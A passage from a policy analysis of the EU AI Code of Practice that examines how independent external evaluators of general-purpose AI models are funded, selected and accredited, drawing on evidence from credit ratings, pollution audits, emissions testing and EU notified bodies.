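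Large firms easily pass independence tests based on the share of revenue that comes from one client. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even a $50 million evaluation fee would be less than 0.1% of that. By that measure, Accenture is much more independent of Anthropic than a 15-person laboratory with one contract, even though it also earns money by promoting Anthropic's products. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. An assessor should therefore count everything a client pays, including for unrelated services, and calculate the share for the business unit that does the evaluation as well as for the whole firm.

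The percentages are most useful for prompting questions. Above 10%, a provider could ask the evaluator to show how it would replace the money. Above 15%, the provider could have a second evaluator review the findings, and it should not let the share stay that high for years. A new organisation's first client will supply nearly all its income, so a fixed limit would keep new evaluators out of the market. Averaging over three years, or allowing a newcomer a limited period above the threshold, would solve this problem but add some risk in the first few evaluations.

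### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A well-known natural experiment on this question comes from credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012).

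The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of roughly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's served as the benchmark because its way of charging did not change during that time. A recession that made bonds riskier in general should have moved both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them points to something that happened at S&P.

While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. They rose only for bonds that would bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

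This is strong evidence that the source of payment affects judgement, but the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong. Investors may have preferred caution, in which case S&P was too strict before 1974. The comparison alone can't show which ratings were right.

The case is in some ways a poor guide to AI evaluation. A bond rating is a single grade on a familiar scale, and a low one raises the issuer's borrowing costs. Under the Code, the provider makes the final judgement on risk, so a lenient evaluator has less direct power over the outcome. The researchers could also detect the shift because two agencies rated the same bonds. Two evaluators rarely test the same AI model for the same risk, so a similar drift could go unnoticed for years.

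More worryingly, S&P would have passed a 10% test for nearly all its clients, because no single issuer can have provided more than a small part of its income. The bias came from relying on issuers as a class. An evaluator with ten AI companies as clients, each paying a tenth of its income, might likewise learn that the whole industry prefers reassuring reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

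A share-of-income test therefore limits only the pressure from a single client. The bond study supports also considering how much of an evaluator's income comes from all AI developers together.

### Contingent fees and fixed fees

The Code does not mention contingent fees, which are payments that depend on the result. But a bonus for a favourable result would give the provider influence over the evaluator's conclusions, and the definition forbids such influence. EU audit law bans contingent fees for financial audits. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on their findings.

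Few contracts would openly promise a bonus for favourable findings, so an assessor should look for terms that have the same effect. Suppose a provider pays €300,000 at the start and €100,000 when it "accepts" the report. If it can refuse for any reason, a quarter of the price depends on whether it likes the conclusions. A payment due on the day the model goes on sale has a similar effect, because a finding that delayed the release would also delay the payment. A discount on future credits also has this effect if the provider may withdraw it at will. The contract can avoid this by tying the last payment to delivery of a complete report and letting a third party settle disputes about completeness.

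A fee can also depend on finding problems, as when companies pay outsiders a reward for each security flaw they find. This suits a search for ways around a model's safeguards, since someone can check each flaw and exaggerated ones earn no reward. It suits the measurement of dangerous capabilities much less well, because an evaluator who earned more for each "dangerous" result would have a reason to choose generous scoring rules, and nobody could easily tell whether it had.

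A fixed fee avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose an evaluator agrees to test a model for €300,000, and each extra week of trying to draw out its abilities costs the evaluator €30,000. Once the planned work has found nothing alarming, another week would cut the evaluator's margin and might produce results the client does not want. The evaluator therefore has two reasons to stop early, which makes the model look safer than it is. A better contract sets a fixed rate for the evaluator's time and a reserve that the evaluator can use without asking permission. Any unused reserve returns to the provider, so the evaluator gains nothing by inventing work.

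Even with a well-drafted fixed fee, an evaluator still hopes to be hired again. A contract covering several models over three years weakens the link between one report and the next payment, as long as the provider cannot easily cancel it. But it also makes the evaluator more dependent on the provider, which becomes a larger and steadier source of its income. Such a contract is less of a risk to independence if the evaluator has other sources of income.

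### Money from outside the client relationship

The other options separate the payer from the company under test. Each one brings a different interest into the evaluation.

| Source of money | Who could cut it off | Likely bias | Available to a Signatory now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fee from the provider | The provider | Leniency, and stopping work too early | Yes |
| Pooled levy on providers | The managers of the fund | Leniency towards the industry, or towards the managers' preferences | Only if providers agree to set one up |
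| Public money | Governments and parliaments | Political and industrial interests | Yes, if a public body takes part |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The risks that donors care about | Yes, if an evaluator has the funds |

Under a pooled levy, every provider pays into a common fund, for example in proportion to its revenue, and the fund pays the evaluators. If the €0.5 million in the worked example came from a fund to which the provider had contributed a tenth, €50,000 would be traceable to that provider, or 1.25% of the evaluator's resources. The provider would also owe its contribution whatever the evaluator found. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined this kind of central payment with random assignment of auditors.

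Industries have set up shared inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, the name of the German organisations that now inspect cars and certify medical devices. Because the association also insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if its inspectors were careless. A fund for AI evaluation would not have this incentive unless it also paid for the harm, and much of the harm from the Code's four risks would be too large for any fund to cover.

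Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and the second is harder. If the providers choose the fund's managers, the managers may favour evaluators who cause little trouble. If a regulator chooses the managers, evaluators will adapt to the regulator's preferred methods, and a team with an unusual approach may get nothing. A fund could limit this by setting aside part of its money for work that doesn't meet its own criteria.

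The EU also faces a legal obstacle, because the Code is voluntary and cannot impose a levy. Signatories could agree to set up a fund, but Meta, which did not sign, could stay out while its competitors paid. A compulsory levy would need legislation. Requiring evaluation by law doesn't by itself solve the payment problem. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, but its law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, has each developer "retain" the auditor.

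A publicly funded government institute has no need to win the next contract, but its budget depends on politicians. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may prefer not to publish a damaging report on one of them, and a ministry that uses a model has a reason to overlook its faults. The Code's definition would not exclude such an institute, because it covers only ties to the Signatory. Public funding also makes taxpayers bear a cost that providers create and could easily afford, and one of Kalkar and colleagues' research questions is how to avoid this.

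The EU's AI Office could also have a conflict of interest. It plans to score evaluators, and it already pays METR for technical advice. The contract is small, and nothing suggests that it has affected anyone's judgement. But if the office became a main source of income for evaluators, it might give better scores to those that advised it, or people might suspect it of doing so. Evaluators might also hesitate to criticise the office's handling of a model. Someone outside the office could score the evaluators it pays.

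Philanthropy has so far funded METR's unpaid work, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Donors can support work that no company would commission, and METR regards independent funding as crucial to choosing its own research. But donors decide which subjects to fund. Those who fear a loss of human control over AI will pay for tests of that risk, while tests for manipulation may go unfunded. An evaluator that depends on such donors may also notice that alarming results attract more attention and money than dull ones. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry.

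Donations have the further drawback that a foundation paying for an evaluation the Code requires subsidises the provider, because it covers part of the provider's compliance costs. That might be acceptable while the field is young. If the arrangement became permanent, charities would be paying the compliance costs of some of the world's richest companies, and donors could stop at any time. This is already a practical question, because Anthropic is in talks with METR and other nonprofit evaluators that plan to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

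A mixture of funding sources is probably the best an evaluator can manage today, because the funders' biases differ. A group funded by one fee-paying provider, two foundations and a public contract has to satisfy funders who want different things, and none of them can close it down alone. The mixture helps only if the sources are separate. Two foundations whose wealth comes from shares in the same AI company would both lose money if that company did badly.

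A Signatory that pays a fee should disclose it. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of auditors' financial relationships to be mandatory, but the Code does not require it. The Model Report could state the fee, any credits and other benefits from the Signatory's group, the share of the evaluator's resources that these make up, and the dates and conditions of payment. Providers that regard the fee as confidential can still publish the share in bands, such as under 10%, 10 to 15% and over 15%, and send the exact figures to the AI Office.

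## How the evaluator is chosen and the choice justified

The Code leaves the choice of evaluator to the Signatory, which runs the search, makes the appointment and writes the explanation for the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues describe the procedure in a few lines, so the Signatory must settle most of the details itself.

### The search and its calendar

The Code mentions a public call open for 20 business days only as an example in the exception for failed searches, so a Signatory that already knows a qualified and independent evaluator may appoint it directly. A call is still useful because it can reach teams the Signatory doesn't know and leaves dated evidence of the search, which the Signatory will need if it ends up without an evaluator.

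A good call sets out a separate job for each systemic risk. It gives the dates, the level of access, the security requirements and the payment terms. It also lists the selection criteria, which the provider should fix before reading any applications. The provider should publish the call and also send it to evaluators it knows.

Word of a call spreads quickly in such a small field. The European Commission's June call gave experts nine days to apply for the July workshop, and the Commission still found 20 organisations to select. But applying to attend an online meeting takes far less work than offering to test an unreleased model, so 20 business days is not a generous period for appointing an evaluator.

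The Code also calls for the Signatory to promptly notify the evaluators it has identified, but does not specify what the notice should contain. This is presumably so they can free up staff and prepare their security, so a useful notice would include the risk to be evaluated, the dates and the draft contract.

The Code's figures of 20 business days for a call and at least 20 for most evaluations add up to at least eight weeks, not counting the time to read applications and sign a contract. The calendar below adds assumed times for the other steps.

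| Step | Business days | Where the figure comes from | Latest start before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public call | 20 | The Code's example | 15 weeks |
| Choosing and notifying the evaluator | 5 | Assumption | 11 weeks |
| Contract, background checks and setting up access | 20 | Assumption | 10 weeks |
| Evaluation | 20 | The Code's guide for most evaluations | 6 weeks |
| Studying the results and deciding whether the risk is acceptable | 10 | Assumption | 2 weeks |

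A provider that opens its call eight weeks before release therefore cannot finish in time. The call closes four weeks before release, choosing an evaluator takes another week, and the contract would be ready a week after the planned release. The provider must then postpone the model by seven weeks or report that it failed to appoint anyone. Commercial pressure favours reporting failure, and the provider may sincerely believe that the market failed to supply an evaluator.

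Whether the provider can use the exception depends on whether its search was "early", a term the Code does not define. The sensible reading is that a search is early if it starts soon enough for an evaluator, once found, to complete the evaluation. On that reading, the eight-week search started too late, even though the call was open for the full 20 business days.

The AI Office can check whether a provider began looking for an evaluator early by comparing the start of the search with the date the provider notified the Commission about the model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the condition for the systemic-risk class. Developers plan their computing well before a large training run, so they often know this months before release. A provider that notified the Commission in January, opened its call for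 evaluators in May and released the model in July would have trouble describing its search as early.

A provider can search for evaluators before its model is finished. It could run one call a year, check the candidates' expertise and security, and agree standard contracts with two or three evaluators per risk. The first three steps in the table would then take only a week or two for each model. However, new evaluators could wait a year for a chance to apply, and the provider would get used to working with the same few teams.

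### Explaining the choice, or the lack of one

Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to contain "an explanation of the choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria". Suppose six teams apply to test a model for cyber offence. Two have never evaluated a model, one cannot isolate its test network, and one depends on the provider for most of its income. Two good candidates remain, and the provider picks the one that has tested its models before. A list of that team's publications and past projects might satisfy the wording, but it would show only that the team was qualified. The AI Office would learn much more if the report explained why the provider preferred that team to the other good candidate.

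A full explanation would therefore give the dates of the search, every applicant and the outcome for each, the reasons for the final choice, and the name of the person who made it. The provider can leave unsuccessful applicants out of anything it publishes, since some would not want clients to know they had been rejected, but it has no such reason to withhold them from the AI Office, which must keep the information confidential.

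If the Signatory appointed nobody, Measure 7.4 requires it to justify that. If the reason is that the model is similarly safe, the Signatory must show how the model meets each condition. If the reason is a failed search, it should show when the search began, whom it approached and why each candidate dropped out. Stating only that there were "no suitable applicants" is not enough. The AI Office needs to know whether candidates lacked expertise, rejected the terms or could not start in time, because the Signatory could have prevented the last two.

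The reporting rule does not clearly cover a Signatory that appoints evaluators for only some risks. It requires this justification if "no" independent external evaluator took part, and an explanation of the choice if "at least one" did. Under a literal reading, a Signatory that appointed a cyber expert and nobody for the other three risks would only have to explain the cyber appointment. Because Appendix 3.5 applies risk by risk, the better reading requires a justification for each risk without an evaluator. A Signatory can avoid the ambiguity by reporting on all four risks separately.

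A Signatory that delays its full report by up to 15 business days must still send an interim report. The interim report must describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model, but it need not explain why the Signatory chose those evaluators. The AI Office could therefore wait up to three weeks for that explanation after learning that an evaluation influenced a release.

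Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. The choice of evaluator surely counts as one. The Code requires providers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years, but it sets no retention period for records of these decisions. In its comments on the draft enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute noted a five-year limitation period for fines and enforcement. A prudent provider would therefore keep records of its search for an evaluator for at least five years, or for ten to match the evaluation descriptions.

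### Selection after release

Selection is more open under Measure 3.5, because the published criteria let an evaluator see in advance what it has to show and complain publicly if the provider seems to ignore the criteria. For evaluations before release, the provider explains its choice to the AI Office afterwards.

The Code also gives evaluators chosen under Measure 3.5 protections that it does not spell out for the earlier ones. A Signatory may not retaliate legally or technically against them for their tests or publications if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of their findings.

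One reason for the difference may be that a call for testers can reveal an unreleased product. That justifies leaving the model's name and release date out of a call, but a provider could publish its general criteria for evaluators at any time without revealing an unreleased product. The Code does not prevent a Signatory from using one published set of criteria for both stages, with stricter security requirements for unreleased models.

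Measure 3.5 can also expose a poor choice of evaluator. An evaluator whom the provider passed over before release can apply for access afterwards, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. If it finds a dangerous ability that the appointed evaluator missed, the provider may have to update its Model Report. However, this check happens only after release, and the provider decides on these applications too.

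### How the provider's choice can bend the result

A provider may choose an evaluator because it expects a favourable report, even if that evaluator meets every condition in the glossary. Kalkar and colleagues observe that AI developers largely control what outsiders assess, who tests it and how the results are interpreted. A provider that chooses its evaluator gains influence over all three without breaching a contract or making a threat.

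The simplest way for a provider to exploit its choice of evaluator is to hire a lenient one. This need not involve dishonesty, because competent teams follow different conventions. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI took the cautious approach and counted the refusal as a success, because Astra might have been able to do the task. An evaluator that scored refusals as failures would rate the model less capable from the same transcripts, and a provider that knows both teams' conventions can roughly predict the result it will get from each.

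The AI Office could look for cases where measured ability drops after a change of evaluator, even though the new model is stronger on other tests. It would need several such cases before drawing conclusions, because chance alone can produce large gaps. If a model's true success rate on a task is 30% and two equally careful evaluators each make 50 attempts, their results will differ by up to about 18 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the Code's vice-chairs, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when tests cover whole systems rather than single models.

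A provider could also give three evaluators early access and let two of them drop out after disappointing first results. Measure 7.4 covers only "available" reports, and an unfinished report may never become available. But the Signatory must also describe the access and resources it gave external evaluators, so the AI Office can compare that description with the reports it receives and ask about any evaluator that had access but produced no report.

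Narrowing the questions is harder to detect, since every answer in the report may be correct. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results much beyond the specific settings of a test. A provider worried about long, autonomous cyber-attacks could hire a team that specialises in short puzzles and truthfully report a low score. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record which version they tested, under what conditions, and what they left out. An assessor can then compare this record with the risk scenarios that the Code requires the Signatory to develop. If no external test covers the scenario that most worries the provider, the provider should have to explain why.

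The provider also influences what evaluators hear from its staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear such contact will tell evaluators less, and evaluators will find it harder to ask good questions about problems they have not heard of.

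Finally, a provider can decline to reappoint an evaluator that criticized its model without giving a reason, because the Code only requires it to explain its choice of the evaluator it appoints. An assessor would have to compare several Model Reports to see whether evaluators tend to disappear after unwelcome findings. Even that pattern would be ambiguous, since a provider may also change evaluators because a team lacks capacity or a new model raises different risks.

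Outsiders can infer little about a provider's reasons from one case. Martino Lena describes how Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although a few days later its chief executive promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Lena says good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or a mixture could explain either decision. Nothing public shows that the institute's earlier findings played a part. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgement calls and require them to record their decision and reasons at each. Choosing, changing and dropping an evaluator would belong on that list.

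The threat of being dropped mostly affects evaluators before any provider acts on it. If an evaluator softens a sentence in the hope of another contract, the record will not show it, and the provider may never know. This is the main reason to ask whether providers should choose their evaluators at all. Evidence of this effect has to come from industries with many more inspections to compare.

### Evidence from pollution audits and vehicle tests

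In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers kept the existing system for a control group and moved 233 randomly selected plants to a new one.

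Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another technical agency repeated some of the readings soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, when about 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The better reports also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

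This is the best evidence available that the way companies hire inspectors can corrupt inspection, since random selection of the plants rules out most other explanations. But every treated plant got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of taking away the plants' choice of auditor, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy. Possibly the repeat readings produced most of the improvement, and plants could have gone on choosing their auditors with little harm. Or the repeat readings may have failed without the other changes, because an auditor who reported accurately would have lost clients to one who did not.

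The difference matters for the Code because checking is the part the AI Office could most easily copy. The office can demand many more transcripts than the few random samples in the Model Report. Having someone rescore a few hundred of them would roughly match Gujarat's repeat readings. Rescoring would catch false scores but, like peer review, would miss a poor attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

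*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) isolates competition for customers better, but its design is weaker. It analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers chose where to have their cars tested, and the state limited the price, so garages could not compete much on price. A driver whose car is close to the emissions limit wants a garage that will pass it.

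Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. New garages seem to have used leniency to win their first customers.

The study did not assign competitors to garages at random. The researchers could adjust for recorded features of the cars, but busy areas may differ in other ways, such as how well drivers maintain their vehicles before a test. Every driver in the study could choose a garage, so the study cannot show that assigning cars to garages would have fixed the problem.

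Neither market is much like AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors did routine work that a second team could repeat within days, and New York had thousands of nearly interchangeable garages. AI evaluators are few, they differ in skill, and many joined the field because they worry about AI's risks. An evaluator known for leniency would also lose the confidence of researchers and the press, whereas garages have little need for that confidence.

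Still, the vehicle study is a warning about what may happen as the field grows. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI said soon afterwards that it was finalising contracts with several. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, interface's position statement on the Code (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), proposes that the EU and its member states build up the market with competitions, grants and funding. More evaluators would make it harder for a provider to claim that it found nobody, but would also give it more chances to find a lenient one. Start-ups without clients may be the most willing to be lenient.

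### Taking the choice from the provider

A regulator could limit the choice with a list of approved evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission might use its network to create a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers, whom companies and the Commission could hire. The network would be a poor basis for such a list in its current form. According to the European Commission's June call, its members are the people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in either of two workshops, in December 2024 and April 2025. Taking part in a workshop is not evidence that someone can test a model.

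American states have begun to draw up lists of evaluators in other ways. Kalkar and colleagues report that a Californian law of September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use designated organisations. Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations. A list keeps out clearly unqualified evaluators and saves each provider from repeating the same checks. However, providers can still choose whichever approved evaluator they prefer, and evaluators still want to be hired again.

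Random assignment deals with both problems. If a neutral body draws one evaluator from three qualified for a risk, each has a one-in-three chance of the next job whatever it wrote in its last report, so the provider can't reward leniency or punish criticism. The draw should include only teams with expertise in that risk and no disqualifying ties. Somebody other than the provider should compile the pool, or the provider could fill it with friendly candidates. The main obstacle is the small number of evaluators. For loss of control, only one or two teams may be available when a provider needs them, and a draw requires at least two.

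The Code requires Signatories to ensure that qualified, independent evaluators test the model, but does not require them to choose the evaluators themselves. Several Signatories could therefore agree to let a university or a standards body draw the evaluators by lot. A provider that joined such a scheme alone would risk tougher evaluations than its competitors, so none has much reason to go first.

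Mandatory rotation would limit how long a provider can use the same organisation. A new evaluator brings new methods and may find what its predecessor missed, which gives the predecessor a reason to be careful. But, as with rotating staff, the newcomer has to learn, so its first evaluation may be its weakest. Rotation also restricts choice in a small field. If there were only three evaluators, and each had to sit out two terms after serving one, the provider could choose only the initial order, which would then repeat. That would prevent it from shopping for a favourable evaluator, but if one evaluator closed, neither of the others would be eligible to serve its next term.

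A regulator's veto would be a lighter intervention. The provider would propose an evaluator, and the AI Office would have, say, ten business days to object, with silence counting as consent. This would let the office stop an obviously unsuitable appointment before the evaluation rather than after release. It would add two weeks unless the office reviewed the proposal during contract talks. The office would also find it awkward to criticise a later evaluation by an evaluator it had let through. The office has no power under the Code to block an appointment, although a provider could ask for its opinion informally.

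The most complete solution is for the AI Office to commission evaluations itself, which Article 92 of the Act already allows. According to Digital Watch, the Commission's draft procedural rules would have let it make a provider switch off logging that could track its access. An evaluator hired by a provider would have to negotiate for that. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, Martino Lena reports.

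Money is one limit on this approach. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) describes the tender as support for the office's enforcement work. If evaluating a model for one risk costs €0.5 million, a round figure for illustration, the whole €9 million would pay for 18 evaluations, enough to test only four models for all four risks. A handful of providers can release that many models within months, and the tender also covers other work. A commissioned evaluation would not replace the Signatory's own duty under Appendix 3.5 either. Article 92 is a tool for investigating providers, and using it routinely before every release would probably require new rules.

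### The providers' case for choosing

Providers can argue that they know which evaluator fits, because they know what is new about a model and whose tools will work with it. An assigned team might spend half its time adapting software that another team already has running. The provider's knowledge is especially useful for loss of control, where evaluation methods are new and differ between groups. But a provider can also use this knowledge to identify the team least likely to find a problem. Fit is therefore a better reason to consult the provider about the pool of candidates than to let it make the final choice alone.

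Trust also matters, because a provider will tell more to people it knows. It could give an evaluator assigned by a regulator only what the rules required, and that evaluator might find less than a chosen one with deeper access. METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring systems depended on access that no law obliged the company to give. Soder and Oueslati, who favour a strong role for the AI Office, also want assessors with whom providers feel confident sharing information. A right to reject an assigned evaluator on stated security grounds would meet much of this concern, if someone other than the provider judged those grounds.

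Speed is the easiest part of the case to check. A team that tested the previous model already has a contract, working accounts and software that runs, which could save most of the five weeks scheduled for choosing and contracting an evaluator. The public also benefits, since time saved on paperwork can go into testing. But randomly assigning evaluators from a pool vetted in advance would save nearly as much time, and a provider that starts 15 weeks ahead has little need to save any.

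Another argument for letting the Signatory choose its evaluators is that it has to answer for them. If a regulator picked the team and the team missed a dangerous ability, the Signatory could reasonably deny responsibility. Any system that takes the choice away from the Signatory has to settle who answers for a bad evaluation, and none of the alternatives does so automatically.

A company can keep the choice of evaluator away from the people who want to sell the model. Under the Code, a large Signatory can assign some responsibility for risk to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. That executive could choose the evaluator, and the board's risk committee could approve any change of evaluator after a critical report. Both still work for the company, so this would separate the choice from the launch schedule but not make it independent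 of the company.

For the risks where a model comes closest to the provider's own limit, a provider could go further and appoint two evaluators. It would choose one for fit, and an outside body would draw the other by lot from the remaining qualified candidates. Each would publish its findings before seeing the other's. AI evaluation lacks the kind of evidence found in Gujarat, and a steady gap between the findings of chosen and drawn evaluators over several models would provide it. A second evaluator would roughly double the cost for those risks, and where only one qualified team exists, there would be no other candidate to draw.

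## Accreditation modelled on notified bodies

Someone has to decide which evaluators are eligible, whether a provider picks its evaluator or a neutral body draws one by lot. For many products, from lifts to pacemakers, EU countries make that decision by designating "notified bodies", organisations that check whether a product meets EU law before it goes on sale. The AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in regulated products or in sensitive uses such as biometric identification, but not to general-purpose models. A notified body could offer its services as an external evaluator, but its designation would not prove that it can test a general-purpose model for systemic risks.

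### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Articles 28 to 39 of the Act set out the procedure. Every member state must have a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, according to *Article 28* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, the one organisation that formally confirms the competence of the country's laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.

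A candidate applies to the authority of the country where it is established. It lists the kinds of assessment and AI system it wants to cover, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it must supply documents proving that it meets the substantive requirements in Article 31. The officials who decide on the application must not be the ones who assessed the candidate.

The authority may then notify the Commission and the other member states, but only of bodies that satisfy Article 31 (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure* reproduces the rule). The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the body can start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list.

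If an authority finds that a notified body does not meet the requirements, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. The Commission must also investigate where there are reasons to doubt a body's competence (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*). If the member state fails to act, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself. Certificates from a body that has lost its designation can stay valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk and another body takes responsibility for them.

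The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made it easier to enter this system but did not change Articles 31 to 39. An organisation that wants designation under both the AI Act and an EU product law can now make a single application where the product law provides for one. Existing notified bodies under certain product laws may assess high-risk AI if their current notification already covers Article 31's core points on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes lets authorities limit each designation to the products, biometric uses and technologies that a body understands, but none of its three groups of codes is for systemic risks.

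### Laboratory and inspection standards

An accreditation body normally judges candidates against an international standard. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its methods measure what it claims, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that let someone repeat the work, and compare its results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, whose work, such as an engineer's examination of a lift, depends more on professional judgement. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, held training on a new edition of the inspection standard in July 2026.

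Testing whether a model can write attack code resembles laboratory work, while an embedded review of how a company monitors its AI agents is closer to inspection. An organisation that offers both might therefore need two accreditations.

Accreditation applies to a stated scope, such as one kind of test on one kind of material. An accreditation body could therefore accredit an evaluator separately for each of the Code's systemic risks.

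### Article 31 applied to external evaluators

The table compares Article 31, as given in the European Commission's *Article 31*, with the Code.

| Article 31 demand | Nearest rule in the Code | Would it transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establishment under a member state's law | None | Badly, because many leading evaluators are American or British |
| Independence from the provider, its competitors and other operators with an economic interest | No dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or associates | Well |
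| No direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and no conflicting consultancy | A suitable conflict-of-interest policy | The consultancy rule would; the rest needs rewriting |
| Confidentiality procedures and professional secrecy | An agreement to protect commercially confidential information | Only with an exception for publishing findings |
| "Suitable" cybersecurity | "Appropriate" security protocols | Yes, but it is no more precise |
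| Competence, and permanent access to enough expert staff | "Significant" expertise in the risk, and evaluation skill | Yes, if small teams can share specialists |
| Liability insurance | None | Only if insurers will cover the work at a price small teams can pay |

The rule on competitors would fill a gap in the Code, whose definition does not clearly exclude an evaluator owned by a rival developer. It would not apply to an investment fund with stakes in both the evaluator and the provider, because the Act's term "operator" covers companies that make, sell or use AI systems, not investors as such.

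Copying Article 31's ban on development and use word for word would cause problems for evaluators. They sometimes train model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models built for study, and they use commercial models as tools every day. The article allows a body to use an assessed system that it needs for its operations, but it has no similar exception for building models for research.

Staff of a notified body must keep secret everything they learn in carrying out their tasks, except from the authorities of the country where they work. If AI evaluators were bound by the same rule, with an exception for the AI Office, a provider could no longer use a broad confidentiality clause to keep an evaluator's report from the regulator. But the rule would also stop evaluators from publishing their methods and findings, and the AI Evaluator Forum regards publication as a condition of credibility.

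The establishment rule would exclude METR and SecureBio, which are American, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Article 39 lets bodies from outside the EU take part if the EU has an agreement with their country. An evaluator could also open a subsidiary in the EU, but the subsidiary would need its own competent staff, which is hard for an organisation with only one team for each risk.

Article 31 does not limit the share of a notified body's income that may come from one client, and it does not mention contingent fees.

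### Choice and payment stay with the provider

The company under assessment normally chooses its notified body and pays the fee. Article 43 of the AI Act lets a provider of biometric AI choose any notified body designated for that work. Designation therefore keeps out incompetent assessors but leaves the rest competing for the same customers. Gujarat's pollution auditors and New York's emissions garages were lenient even though they also had official approval.

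The notified-body system has two rules against shopping around. A provider of biometric AI must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. External evaluators don't issue certificates, so they have no refusals to report. A scheme for them could keep a register of every evaluation that a provider starts, so that abandoned ones stay visible.

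Lawmakers have occasionally taken the choice of assessor away from providers. When police, migration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The July 2026 regulation also makes the Commission responsible for the pre-release assessment of certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, if the law requires outside assessment of them. This comes close to what critics of provider choice want, but it covers the finished system and not the underlying model.

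### The case for accreditation

In interface's position statement on the draft Code, Soder and Oueslati asked the AI Office to accredit its network of evaluators, so as to guarantee their competence, independence and integrity. They also argued that small European companies that build products on the most advanced AI models cannot demand certificates from large technology firms the way car makers demand them from suppliers.

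The practical argument for a shared accreditation scheme is that it would reduce repeated vetting and examine evaluators before they are appointed instead of after a model's release. If ten Signatories each vet the same eight evaluators, there are 80 examinations. A shared scheme would need eight, plus regular checks, so each examination could be thorough.

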